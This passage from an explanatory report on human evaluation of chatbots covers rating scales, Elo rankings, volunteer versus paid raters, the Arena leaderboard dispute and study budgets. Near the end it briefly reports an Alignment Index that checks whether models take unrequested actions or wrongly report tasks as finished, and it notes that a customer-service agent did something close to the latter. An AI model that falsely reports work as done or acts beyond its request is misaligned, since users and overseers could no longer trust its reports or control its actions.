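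Ji's experiment had no Likert condition, so it cannot show how much the finer scale contributed. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, compared scales directly by asking four groups of 40 crowdworkers to judge three chatbots' replies to 50 Reddit conversations. One group used a six-point Likert scale, and another ranked the replies from best to worst. The other two scored each reply from 0 to 999 relative to a reply written by a person, whose value was fixed at 100 for one group and set by a formula for the other.

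| Rating task | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-point Likert scale | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Number relative to a varying value | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Number relative to 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The figures are intraclass correlations, which reach 1 when raters agree perfectly. Continuous scales seem to do better, but Santhanam and Shaikh mark the highest value, 0.95, as the only one that is not statistically significant.

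The reference number is a bigger problem. Ratings of readability and coherence correlated at 0.79 and 0.77 in the two groups that were given one, but at only 0.1 in the Likert group. People may have stayed close to the reference number when rating both qualities, an effect called anchoring. Their agreement would then reflect the number more than the quality of the replies. No group used a continuous scale without a reference number, like Ji's, so the experiment does not show whether such a scale is better than a Likert scale.

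Santhanam and Shaikh also report that people who had never rated dialogue before agreed more than those who had. But the inexperienced group was larger in every condition, in one case by 33 to 7. The coefficients appear to describe group averages, which become more reliable as the group grows, so the difference in agreement may have had little to do with experience.

### Turning choices into a ranking

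Ratings can simply be averaged, but comparisons need another step before they produce a ranking of several systems. Most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a score b and assumes that the chance of i beating j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bᵢ − bⱼ)))

Two systems with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If raters prefer version A of the shop's agent to version B 60% of the time, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.405. Many rankings use the Elo scale, which comes from chess and multiplies this difference by 400/ln 10, about 174. A 60% win rate is a lead of about 70 Elo points.

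Suppose B also beats a third version, C, 60% of the time. The model adds the score differences, which gives A a lead of 0.81 over C, and predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. This lets evaluators rank many systems without testing every pair. The model also assumes one number can describe a system's quality. If raters preferred A to B for accuracy, B to C for warmth and C to A for brevity, no set of scores could reproduce their choices.

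With real data, a program searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. *OSCAR* (2026) does this for 1,689 human votes on six models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts. It counts a tie as half a win for each side and makes the scores add up to zero, since only the differences matter. It also penalizes large scores slightly, because otherwise a system that won all its comparisons would have an infinite score.

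*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) analyses votes from Arena, a public platform where visitors compare two models' replies. It counts ties as half a win but excludes votes that both replies were bad. The resulting ranking shows which models people prefer, but not whether they find any of them good enough. Arena's data also do not identify voters, so an analyst cannot adjust for each voter's habits, as Ji did, or tell how many votes came from one person.

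Agreement also depends on how researchers handle ties. *MindTailor* (2026) cites earlier work on MT-Bench in which two people made the same choice about 63% of the time when ties counted as an answer, and 81% of the time when the researchers left them out. Two people guessing at random would agree a third of the time with ties and half the time without them.

An Elo score looks more precise than the votes behind it justify. If the 60% win rate comes from 100 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about 3 to 144 points. With 1,000 comparisons, it runs from about 49 to 93. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the most influential three in every 100,000 votes was enough to change the leader on Arena. MT-Bench rankings were notably more robust. The researchers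 think this is because MT-Bench used expert raters and carefully constructed prompts.

### Order, wording and instructions

People can judge each chatbot against the first one they rated. Ji and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the six conversations, and Smith and colleagues randomised which of two replies appeared first. Randomising prevents the order from consistently favouring one system, but the order still adds noise to individual ratings.

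Results also depend on the stage of the conversation. In Smith's turn-by-turn choices, raters preferred the larger BlenderBot's first reply to the smaller one's only 26% to 31% of the time, probably because the larger model was less likely to begin with "Hi" or "Hello". The two were about even over the later turns. The researchers dropped the first turn from their main analysis, but in an evaluation of only one or two exchanges, the smaller model would have looked clearly better.

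Smith and colleagues relied on Li and colleagues for the wording of their questions. Li and colleagues had tried several phrasings and kept those that produced the most agreement. Selecting questions this way should help repeatability, but it could also favour a question that people answer from an easy cue such as length, so evaluators need to check what the agreed answers depend on.

Raters may also separate qualities better when they see the questions together. In the turn-by-turn choices, each rater answered only one question, and win rates were similar across questions. Raters who judged a single chatbot saw all three questions side by side and marked 70% of the strong version's replies as engaging and 70% as human-like, but only 44% as interesting. Smith and colleagues suspect that the layout helped, though the two tasks also differed in other ways.

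Ji and colleagues ran their evaluation a third time, assigning topics instead of letting participants choose them. The chatbots' overall scores correlated at 0.984 with those from the first run, so assigning topics affected the results no more than repeating the study without changes had.

### Yes-or-no questions for current models

Evaluators of newer models have faced the same choice between absolute and relative questions. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had five people judge each reply that models such as GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 wrote to continue a scripted conversation. In a paid pilot, annotators had trouble saying which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. The researchers concluded that people see a reply as either reasonable or not, and that forcing a comparison adds noise, so they switched to a yes-or-no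 question. They also cut the scale for similarity of style from five levels to three because pilot participants found five confusing.

In *PresenceBench* (2026), two outside raters split 600 pairs of model replies, with about a fifth of the pairs judged by both. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.959 on whether replies were correct and 0.884 on whether they were adequate, but 0.551 on which reply was better. The gap may partly reflect how good current models are, because raters can easily agree on correctness if nearly every reply is correct, and choosing between two sound replies is more a matter of taste.

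Raters sometimes agree fairly well on preferences. *HEART* (2026) had 15 people compare each pair of replies, one from a person and one from a model, in emotional-support conversations, and reports a kappa of 0.673. The two coefficients are not directly comparable, and replies from a person and a model may differ more than replies from two models.

*PresenceBench* made preference conditional on correctness, so a wrong reply could not win by being more appealing. The same rule would suit Ana's shop, which could first check yes-or-no facts, such as whether the refund went to her card, and then ask people to compare two versions of the agent only on returns that both had handled correctly.

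## Does it matter why people take part?

Ana's shop could pay a crowdworker to play her, but the worker would take part for different reasons and under different conditions. Ana wants her £40 back, may be typing on a crowded bus, and can close the window whenever she likes. The worker has no kettle or refund at stake and may lose the fee by giving up halfway.

Ana has intrinsic motivation, meaning she takes part out of need, interest or enjoyment rather than for pay. Motive can affect an evaluation by changing what people say to the system, and therefore which faults appear. It can also affect who stays to give a rating, because crowdworkers usually finish even when they are annoyed, whereas annoyed volunteers leave.

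### Callers who needed a bus

Let's Go was an automated telephone line for bus times in Pittsburgh. It answered calls in the evening and at night, when the transport authority's staff were off duty, so most callers really needed bus times. In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) compared 200 of these calls with 102 calls from 39 people they had recruited at the University of Pittsburgh.

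Ai and colleagues first reviewed 15 earlier studies to copy the usual laboratory practice. Most of those studies had recruited students or colleagues, set them fixed tasks and paid them whether or not they succeeded, so the researchers did the same. Their recruits called from a landline in the laboratory, practised for two minutes and then asked about three trips. The researchers presented the trips as maps and pictures to avoid suggesting any wording.

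A call counted as complete if the system got enough information to search the timetable and told the caller the result. Recruits completed 80.7% of their calls and real callers 67%, even though one of the recruits' three trips required a change of bus, which the system was not built to handle. Recruits used more words per turn and took more turns per call. Real callers more often interrupted, pressed the phone's keys and asked for help. The system's first recording contained only background noise in 20% of the real calls and 2% of the recruits' calls.

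The two groups also wanted different things. Most real callers opened with a route number because they already knew their bus and only needed the time. Recruits often began with a place because the researchers had given them a trip to plan. Ai and colleagues conclude that the best design for one group may not be best for the other. For example, real callers ask for help more often but also interrupt more, so they need shorter help messages.

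This kind of difference can change which system wins. In *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, Black, Burger and colleagues report on a competition to run the same bus line. Speech researchers, mostly from outside Pittsburgh, first called each system using set scenarios. The organisers dropped one system that had connection problems and poor results, and gave each of the others 14 days of calls from the public. The table shows the share of calls that ended with a correct answer.

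| System | Speech researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% |

System 3 won easily with the researchers but lost to System 4 with the public. The gap between the two systems is about two and a half times its standard error in both columns, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Black and colleagues trace much of it to speech recognition. System 3's word error rate was 28% for the researchers and 42% for the public, while System 4's rose only from 28% to 36%. System 4 asked for one piece of information at a time, which probably helped it understand people who had no practice with such systems.

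Neither comparison isolates motive. The public also called from noisier places, and they knew the city. Some of their calls may have been counted as failures only because the caller hung up when the bus arrived. But an evaluator who recruits students or colleagues changes motive and these other conditions together. If Ana's shop tested agents on its own staff, it might well choose the one that best handles complete, tidy requests, which most customers don't write.

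### A treasure hunt on the web and in the laboratory

Volunteers on the web are much cheaper to recruit than laboratory subjects, but the evaluator has less control over them. Koller, Striegnitz and colleagues (2009) ran the same evaluation in both settings to see whether the results would match, in *Validating the web-based evaluation of NLG systems*. In their game, GIVE, a player hunts for treasure in a virtual 3D building while one of five competing programs writes directions.

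Anyone could play on the web, and 374 people played in the building that both experiments used. The laboratory experiment had 91 players from a college campus, and the researchers asked them not to quit and to fill in the whole questionnaire. Each experiment compared ten pairs of programs on 17 measures, so it could have found up to 170 significant differences. Twenty-six differences were significant only on the web, and six only in the laboratory. Wherever both experiments found a significant difference, they ranked the two programs in the same order.

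The web's advantage probably comes from having four times as many players. The agreement between the web and laboratory results is reassuring, but parts of the test were easy. Four of the five programs led at least 93% of laboratory players to the treasure, and the fifth led only 17%. On that measure, the laboratory results distinguished only the fifth program from the others, which almost any method would have done.

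The scores did not match as well as the rankings did. Web players succeeded less often, partly because fewer of them knew English well. Their ratings were also incomplete, because players who failed tended to skip the question about overall quality.

| How the game ended | Web players who answered | Their mean rating (of 7) | Laboratory players who answered | Their mean rating (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
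| Found the treasure | 93% | 4.9 | 100% | 5.4 |
| Lost | 48% | 3.4 | 94% | 3.3 |
| Quit | 16% | 3.3 | nobody quit | – |

The web players who answered gave an average rating of about 4.6. If everyone had answered, and those who didn't had felt the same as respondents whose games ended the same way, the average would have been about 4.3. Missing answers inflate the ratings of weak programs more, because more of their players lose or quit and don't answer, so the gap between good and bad programs also looks smaller. Koller and colleagues dealt with this by comparing ratings only from successful games, which makes the two experiments comparable but leaves out the people whom the programs served worst.

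They still think web players are in a more natural situation than laboratory participants whom researchers have discouraged from quitting a frustrating task. An evaluator can keep that advantage by recording how every session ends, whether or not the person fills in a questionnaire. For Ana's shop, this would mean counting the customers who close the window before the survey appears.

Unpaid players are not necessarily keen. In *Report on the Second NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments*, Koller, Striegnitz and colleagues describe a second round of the game, which attracted 1,825 plays. The task was harder this time, and the seven programs had success rates between 3% and 47%. On a scale from −100 to 100, players' average agreement with "I enjoyed solving the overall task" was negative for every program. Most of the players who quit or lost did so near the beginning.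 Poor directions for the later rooms would have had little effect on a program's results, because few players got that far.

### Players who can walk away

Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020), in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, used another game, LIGHT, to measure chatbots' quality by how often players chose to continue. LIGHT is a free role-playing game set in a fantasy world. The player and a chatbot are each given a character, such as a thief or a queen, and send six messages apiece. The player can then move to a new location, wait for another character to arrive, switch to new roles or stop. The game picks a chatbot at random for each round, and a chatbot's continue rate is the share of its rounds after which the player played another.

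The game attracted 13,188 players. Facebook, where the researchers worked, paid for advertisements but did not pay the players. Each message cost about a fifth as much as a message in an earlier set of LIGHT dialogues written by crowdworkers. The researchers used the players' messages to compare chatbots and to train better ones.

Continue rates ranged from 68% to 75%. Surprisingly, players left the larger model more often. Its continue rate was 3.2 percentage points lower on average (with a margin of 0.7), even though it had 622 million parameters to the smaller model's 90 million and did better on automatic tests. To find out why, Shuster and colleagues paid crowdworkers to chat with one version of each model, mark the faults in its replies and give an overall score.

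| Crowdworkers' judgement | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that contradicted earlier ones | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Replies with the wrong character or place | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| Off-topic replies | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| Repetitive or boring replies | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Overall score | 3.67 | 3.69 |

The larger model made fewer mistakes, but it was boring more than twice as often and its replies were about two words shorter. Unpaid players, unlike paid workers, don't have to finish the conversation. Shuster and colleagues suggest that these players will forgive a mistake if the game is still fun but have no reason to put up with boredom.

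That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. There were only about 90 paid conversations per model, so the crowdworkers may have had a slight preference that the test was too small to detect. The overall score also combined how much fun the workers said they had with whether they would have a similar conversation again. The workers did notice the boredom when they marked individual replies, so if the researchers had paid only for those fault labels and taken boredom seriously, they could have guessed what the players would do.

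The continue rate has weaknesses. When the researchers changed the game to offer several ways to go on instead of one, the rate rose by 3.3 points with the same chatbot, as much as the difference between the two models. They therefore compared only chatbots that had been in the game at the same time. Players also earned stars for good acting, badges and a place on a leaderboard, so some may have kept talking to a chatbot they found dull in order to collect points.

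Players and crowdworkers also talked about different things. The word "stab" was 8.5 times as common in the game as in the crowdworkers' dialogues, and "smiles" was 12.9 times as common. Crowdworkers wrote more about farms, crops and villagers. The comparison is imperfect because the crowdworkers wrote both sides of their dialogues, while the players were talking to a chatbot. Still, a system that crowdworkers have tested mainly by talking about farming has had little testing with players who threaten violence.

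Continue rate is a reasonable measure for a game or a companion app, but it would be a bad one for a returns agent, because a customer who is still typing after 20 minutes probably has a problem the agent hasn't solved.

### Can pay make people less careful?

In the position paper *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that relying on pay alone can make the data worse, because it pushes out whatever interest people had in the task. They say workers then look for the quickest way to finish, which now includes handing the job to a language model. The platform responds with more checks and incentives, which make the work even less interesting.

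Their main psychological evidence is the overjustification effect, in which a reward weakens an existing interest. In a 1973 experiment, researchers promised a reward to some preschool children who liked drawing. After the rewards stopped, these children spent less of their free time drawing than children who had received no reward or an unexpected one. Raters also judged their drawings to be slightly worse.

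The children already liked drawing. Few crowdworkers enjoy rating chatbots as much, so paying them may do little to reduce their interest, and most would not take part without the money. The experiment is a better warning to someone who already has keen volunteers and is thinking of paying them. Santy and colleagues do not propose abolishing pay, and they accept that small rewards can get people started.

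Evidence from an online game suggests the opposite. In Night Knights, pairs of players sorted NASA photographs into six categories and scored points when they agreed. For one month in 2017, the organisers offered a prize of a place on an expedition to watch a solar eclipse in the United States. *Interplay of Game Incentives, Player Profiles and Task Difficulty in Games* (Re Calegari and Celino, 2018) compared that month with the four months on either side.

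| | Before the contest | During the contest | After the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 4 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| Photographs classified | 1,830 | 24,600 | 1,300 |
| Minutes played per person | 5.5 | 65 | 4 |

Players were also more accurate during the contest, even though they were working faster. Average accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.81 among occasional players and from 0.83 to 0.90 among frequent ones. None of these gains lasted once the prize was gone.

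The prize may not have made anyone more careful. Only 13 people played both before and during the contest, which was open only to university students in the European Union, so the figures mostly compare different people. Accuracy here also means agreement with the final label, which the game calculated from the players' own answers. The most active and accurate players supplied about 96% of those answers, so their accuracy scores partly measure agreement with their own answers.

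Rewards fit tasks with a correct answer, such as categorizing a photograph of a city at night or checking whether Ana's refund went to her card, better than they fit questions about whether she enjoyed the chat. There is no correct opinion of a chatbot to reward, and a prize for agreeing with other raters would encourage people to guess what the others will say.

Pay and interest can also work together. In *Role of Intrinsic Motivation in User Interface Design to Enhance Worker Performance*, Kaveti and Akbar (2020) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label sea creatures in underwater photographs. One group got only instructions. The other also took a practice test and read that the labels would help to protect fish populations. The second group reported more enjoyment and confidence, and labelled the photographs more accurately. But workers had to pass the practice test to continue,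 so the test may have raised accuracy by screening out the weakest workers. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the test but telling only half of them the purpose of the work.

Paid work is hard to replace with games. Santy and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers rarely know how to design a good game, and that a game attracts some groups more than others. They also know of no data-collection game in the field that has lasted. Volunteers can also be careless, as the organisers of ConvAI2 found.

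### Votes from the public

Companies with popular products have less trouble finding people to take part. In the Alexa Prize, Amazon let university teams test their chatbots with users of its Alexa voice assistant, who could rate the chat afterwards. This gave the teams something close to real use, but Shuster and colleagues note that the data and models were not shared with other researchers, so outsiders could not check the results or build on them.

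Arena, the best-known public evaluation of language models, lets anyone vote. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. A visitor types any request, reads two replies and votes for the better one. According to investment analysts at Contrary Research, the platform hides the models' names, so a famous brand gets no advantage. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a ranking.

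The visitors get free use of the models, and many presumably come with a question of their own, so there is much less pretence than in paid role-play. But a visitor votes after reading the replies and before relying on either, and loses nothing by voting carelessly. Someone who asks how to return a kettle can tell which answer is clearer but may not know which one gets the shop's rules right.

Not everybody on Arena votes, either. According to the research firm Sacra, the platform had accumulated 700 million conversations and 82 million votes by June 2026, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some conversations may not have called for a vote, but in GIVE the people who answered were noticeably happier than those who did not. Nobody has published what Arena visitors who didn't vote thought.

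### The dispute over private testing

The most serious criticism of Arena concerns model developers more than voters. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million Arena comparisons. They had become suspicious after entering their own model, Aya Expanse, whose weights anyone can download. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, they explain that it seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than companies' proprietary models. When they asked the organisers about this in November 2024, they learned that some companies were also privately testing several versions of a model.

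The central charge in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is that a few companies could test many versions before release and withdraw the scores they did not like. The paper names Meta, Google and OpenAI as the main beneficiaries and reports that, in the most extreme case, one company tested 27 private versions. The researchers also found that 205 of 243 public models had dropped out of use on the platform, many without any announcement, according to *The Great AI Benchmark Mirage*, a summary by the evaluation company LayerLens.

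Private testing can inflate a score through luck alone. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and each gets about 1,200 votes against well-matched opponents. Each score then has a standard error of about 10 Elo points. The company will publish the highest of the ten scores, which will be about 15 points too high on average, an advantage that a competitor with a single version doesn't have.

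This kind of luck fades if voting continues. Once the published version has 12,000 votes in total, its expected excess has fallen to about 1.5 points. The news site The Decoder reports the objection that treating versions of a model as equal is unrealistic, because they usually differ in ability. A company that tests ten different versions and releases the best may be using the benchmark as intended.

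But the "best" version is the one that Arena's visitors liked most, perhaps because it is more flattering or writes longer answers. The more versions a company can try, the better it can tune its model to these voters' tastes. Collecting more votes corrects for luck but not for this tuning, which matters more to someone who wants to know which model is useful.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It thanked the researchers and said that it planned improvements, but disputed several of their claims. It said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best.

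Showing weaker models less often makes sense for a service that depends on volunteers. Shuster and colleagues noticed that weak chatbots cost more to test in LIGHT because players left them sooner. But a model that appears less often has a less certain score, though not a lower one, and its developer sees fewer examples of what visitors ask for and prefer.

According to The Decoder, Singh and colleagues want Arena to keep the scores of all tested versions visible, limit how many a company can submit at once, share out comparisons more fairly and explain why it removes a model. Publishing every score would do the most to settle the argument, because readers could see how many attempts a company had needed. Ehud Reiter (2025), who studies text generation, partly blamed researchers, calling it a shame that academics go along with such leaderboards instead of insisting on more meaningful evaluation.

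### Arena as a business

Arena is now a company that sells evaluations. When it took its first outside investment in 2025, LMArena promised that it would always be a "neutral, open, community-driven space". That September it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses of model performance based on visitors' feedback. By June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

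Besides collecting preference votes, the platform now measures factual accuracy and how well models work as agents, and visitors can have a model write a program or build a whole project before they judge it. A new Alignment Index covers behaviour that a quick vote could miss. According to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the index measures whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or wrongly reports that a task is finished. In the first, preliminary ranking, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth.

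Ana's agent did something close to the last of these, and she would have voted for it. An index that checks what the agent did is therefore better than asking her.

The commercial service creates a conflict of interest, because Arena earns money from developers whose models it ranks. The charges in *The Leaderboard Illusion* predate the service, so they are not evidence that paying customers get better scores. The more immediate concern is that developers can use the service to tune their models to the tastes of Arena's visitors. Sacra says that customers pay according to how many comparisons, votes and prompts they use, so a developer with more money can learn more about those tastes before visitors judge its model in public.

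The visitors might also object, since they vote without pay and the company sells what it learns from them. Santy and colleagues describe how users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, altered or deleted their posts in protest when AI companies profited from them. Arena's traffic was still growing in 2026, so most of its visitors seem to consider free access to the models a fair exchange. If they changed their minds, they could leave, or keep using the models and vote at random, which would be much harder to notice.

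## What does a sound human evaluation cost?

Unlike Arena, most evaluators have to pay people or, as with the game LIGHT, pay for advertisements to attract them. The cost of a paid evaluation depends on how many conversations it needs, how long people take to hold and rate them, how many raters judge each one, what those people earn, and how much of the work fails the quality checks:

cost = conversations × (minutes to hold + raters × minutes to rate) × cost per minute / share of work that passes

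The cost per minute includes any platform fee. The formula assumes that participants and raters earn the same and fail the checks equally often.

### How many comparisons are enough

The number of conversations depends mainly on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. For pairwise comparisons, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives this approximation:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4 × d²)

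Here n is the number of comparisons, not counting ties, and d is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. For a test at the 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80% power. For a true win rate of 60%, d is 0.1 and n is 2.8² / 0.04, or 196.

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
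|---|---|---|
| 65% | 87 | 117 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 52% | 4,906 | 6,567 |

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar calculation, with about 114 observations needed to tell 65% from 50% at 90% power.

Suppose raters would prefer one of the shop's agents 60% of the time, but the shop pays for only 50 comparisons. The shop has roughly a one-in-four chance of getting a significant result. The better agent must win at least 33 of the 50, or 66%, for the result to be significant in its favour, so any such result will exaggerate its lead. The shop can conclude little from a result that isn't significant, and Lee warns against treating one as evidence that two systems are equally good.

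Close contests are fairly common. Lee examined 34 pairs of models that had at least 200 votes each on Arena, leaving out ties. In six pairs, the win rate was within ten points of 50%. The median distance from 50% among those six was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 votes to detect with 90% power.

A small pilot can give a badly wrong estimate of the gap between two agents. For example, a 56% win rate in 50 comparisons is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 70%. Lee recommends using a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons to estimate the gap before deciding on the full number, but it is safer to decide in advance what difference would change the choice of agent, and use the pilot to find out how long people take and how many fail the checks.

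### How many ratings from each person

Lee's formula assumes independent comparisons. A rater who likes short replies will tend to choose the terser agent every time, so that person's tenth verdict adds less information than a first verdict from someone new. If each person makes m comparisons, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the evaluator has to multiply the required number by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

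With ten comparisons per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the number of comparisons needed rises from 196 to 372. If one person made all of them, even thousands of comparisons would give no more information than ten independent ones. Smith and colleagues limited each worker to one conversation for each combination of chatbot pair and question, partly to stop anyone from having too much influence on the result.

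Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, estimated this effect by resampling real ratings. They simulated two models, made one worse by randomly altering 30% of its responses, and looked for the fewest ratings needed to tell them apart. In one dataset, the same raters had judged batches of 20 social-media comments for toxicity. When the researchers ignored who had given each rating, 500 ratings were enough on seven of eight measures, but when they kept each person's ratings together, five measures needed 2,500 and the other three needed 1,000.

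The researchers tried only a few totals, so when the required total rose from 500 to 2,500, the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. In another dataset, in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations, tracking the raters did not change the required total on seven of the eight measures.

Several people can also rate the same conversation. Suppose that differences between conversations account for 30% of the variation in ratings at Ana's shop, as they did for satisfaction in Müller's study, and that a conversation takes eight minutes to hold and three to rate. Two or three raters per conversation would then give an average as precise as one rater would, in about 17% less paid time, because adding a rating takes less time than holding and rating a new conversation. Ten raters would need about 28% more time than one for the same precision, because extra ratings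 of the same conversations don't average out the differences between conversations.

### The price of each rating task

Finch and colleagues published the costs of their study of four chatbots. The table gives their estimates for 400 conversations of about 30 turns, based on the median time people took and a rate of $20 an hour.

| Work | Minutes per conversation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the conversations | 8.08 | $1,077 |
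| Likert ratings of whole conversations | 2.81 | $374 |
| Comparisons of conversations | 4.35 per pair | $290 |
| Likert ratings of every reply | 19.94 | $2,658 |
| Final set of behaviour labels | 15.17 | $2,023 |
| All 16 behaviour labels | 25.60 | $3,414 |

Comparisons look cheapest because 400 conversations make only 200 pairs when each conversation is used once. Collecting 400 conversations and rating each as a whole would cost about $1,450, most of it for holding the conversations. Using the final behaviour labels instead would bring the total to about $3,100, most of it for rating.

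The team sometimes paid less per hour than it intended, because it had set the fees from an internal pilot. Raters got $0.60 for each whole conversation, which is $20 an hour for someone who finishes in 1.8 minutes. The median rater took 2.81 minutes, earning about $12.80 an hour. Students got a $5 gift card for every six conversations, or about $6.20 an hour at the median time, although the team had aimed for $10. People who already know a task are likely to do it faster than newcomers, so an evaluator should time it with outsiders before setting the pay.

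### A budget for comparing two current agents

Evaluators who recruit through Prolific, a platform that finds people for research studies, must pay participants at least $8 an hour, and Prolific recommends at least $12 (*What is your pricing?*). Prolific adds a fee of 42.857% of pay for companies and 33.3% for universities and non-profits. It also cites research suggesting that, to avoid attracting only a narrow group of people, studies need to pay about $12.50 an hour if they last up to 15 minutes and about $16 an hour if they last half an hour.

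Suppose Ana's shop wants to compare two agents built on different current models. Each participant plays a customer with a return to arrange, talks to both agents in random order and says which handled it better. The shop makes these assumptions:

- It wants an 80% chance of detecting a 60% win rate, so it needs 196 clear preferences, one per participant.
- A fifth of participants with valid data will have no preference.
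- Another 30% of all participants will fail the quality checks, as in the first of Ji's two runs, but the shop will still pay them.
- A session takes half an hour and pays $16 an hour.
- Two outside raters, paid $12.50 an hour, will spend three minutes on each conversation from the valid sessions, and 30% of their work will also fail the checks.
- A pilot will use 35 more participants.

The shop therefore has to recruit 350 people for the main study. Of these, 245 will pass the checks and 196 will express a preference. The 245 valid sessions contain 490 conversations, which take 49 hours for two people to rate, or 70 paid hours after allowing for failed checks.

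| Item | Pay | Cost with company fee |
|---|---|---|
| 350 participants at $8 each | $2,800 | $4,000 |
| 70 hours of outside rating | $875 | $1,250 |
| Pilot with 35 participants | $280 | $400 |
| Total | $3,955 | $5,650 |

A university would pay about $5,270. Detecting a 55% win rate would raise the company's bill to about $21,400. If 44% of participants failed the checks, as in Ji's second run, the main group would cost about $5,000 instead of $4,000. None of these figures includes tax, staff time or the cost of running the agents.

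### Experts, populations and new models

Arranging a return takes no more than half an hour, but current agents also take on work that would take a professional a day. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of models on tasks from 44 occupations, which take a professional seven hours on average. The experts who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience, and OpenAI recruited other experts in the same occupations to grade the results. Graders read the request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled work by models and people.

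Each comparison took more than an hour on average. An expert grading a task for the first time needed 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at the occupation's median wage. For each model, three experts graded each of three attempts at 220 tasks, for a total of 1,980 gradings. At one hour each, that is about a year of full-time work and $94,000 in wages. This estimate is rough, because experts who ranked several pieces of work together could save some reading time, but Patwardhan and colleagues say that median wages probably understate what such experienced people cost.

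Even so, two graders made the same choice only 71% of the time. The models also received the whole request at the start, so experts didn't have to spend time talking to them, as they would in a live evaluation. Live evaluation can take many hours even without experts, as in the Playhouse, where people played with each agent for 183 hours. Some researchers avoid the expense of expert graders by using a language model as the judge, as *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) does for GDPval tasks.

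Testing for several languages or populations multiplies the number of people needed. If the shop wants a separate answer for its English, Polish and Spanish customers, it needs 196 clear preferences from each group. Showing that two groups differ takes even more. If one group prefers an agent 60% of the time and the other 50%, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 390 comparisons in each group. Prolific charges no extra fee for a sample that represents a country's population, so most of the added cost comes from the larger numbers. *Who and What?* (2026) supports collecting many ratings per item but acknowledges that this is difficult for research groups with little money. It suggests first analysing existing data to find the kinds of item on which groups of raters disagree.

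Each new model adds to the cost because the pool of raters changes over time, so evaluators have to test the old agent again alongside the new one. They can reuse saved conversations with the old agent, but they still have to pay raters to compare those with the new ones. If the shop ran its $5,650 comparison every month, it would spend about $68,000 a year.

Sometimes the original pool of raters is no longer available. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports that Amazon set 30 September 2026 as the date to close Mechanical Turk permanently. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that the platform stopped accepting new customers in July. Researchers who want to add a new system to an old Mechanical Turk study will have to rerun its baselines with raters recruited elsewhere.

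### Costs besides pay

Someone has to build the page where people chat and give ratings, write the instructions, and test both. *DialCrowd 2.0* (Huynh, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of 56 language-processing tasks offered on Mechanical Turk during one week in 2021. A quarter had technical faults, and 28% had incomplete, unrelated or vague instructions. The paper's toolkit provides templates for common tasks, including live conversations with a system. The paper also advises releasing a small batch first, because a researcher who finds a fault after collecting all the data may have to pay for everything again.

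Quality checks also take up paid time. Ji and colleagues used their broken chatbot in one of every six conversations. After they also removed the workers who failed the check, only about 47% to 58% of the conversations could count towards the results. If the shop added a ten-minute quality-check conversation to each session, its main group of participants would cost about $5,300 instead of $4,000.

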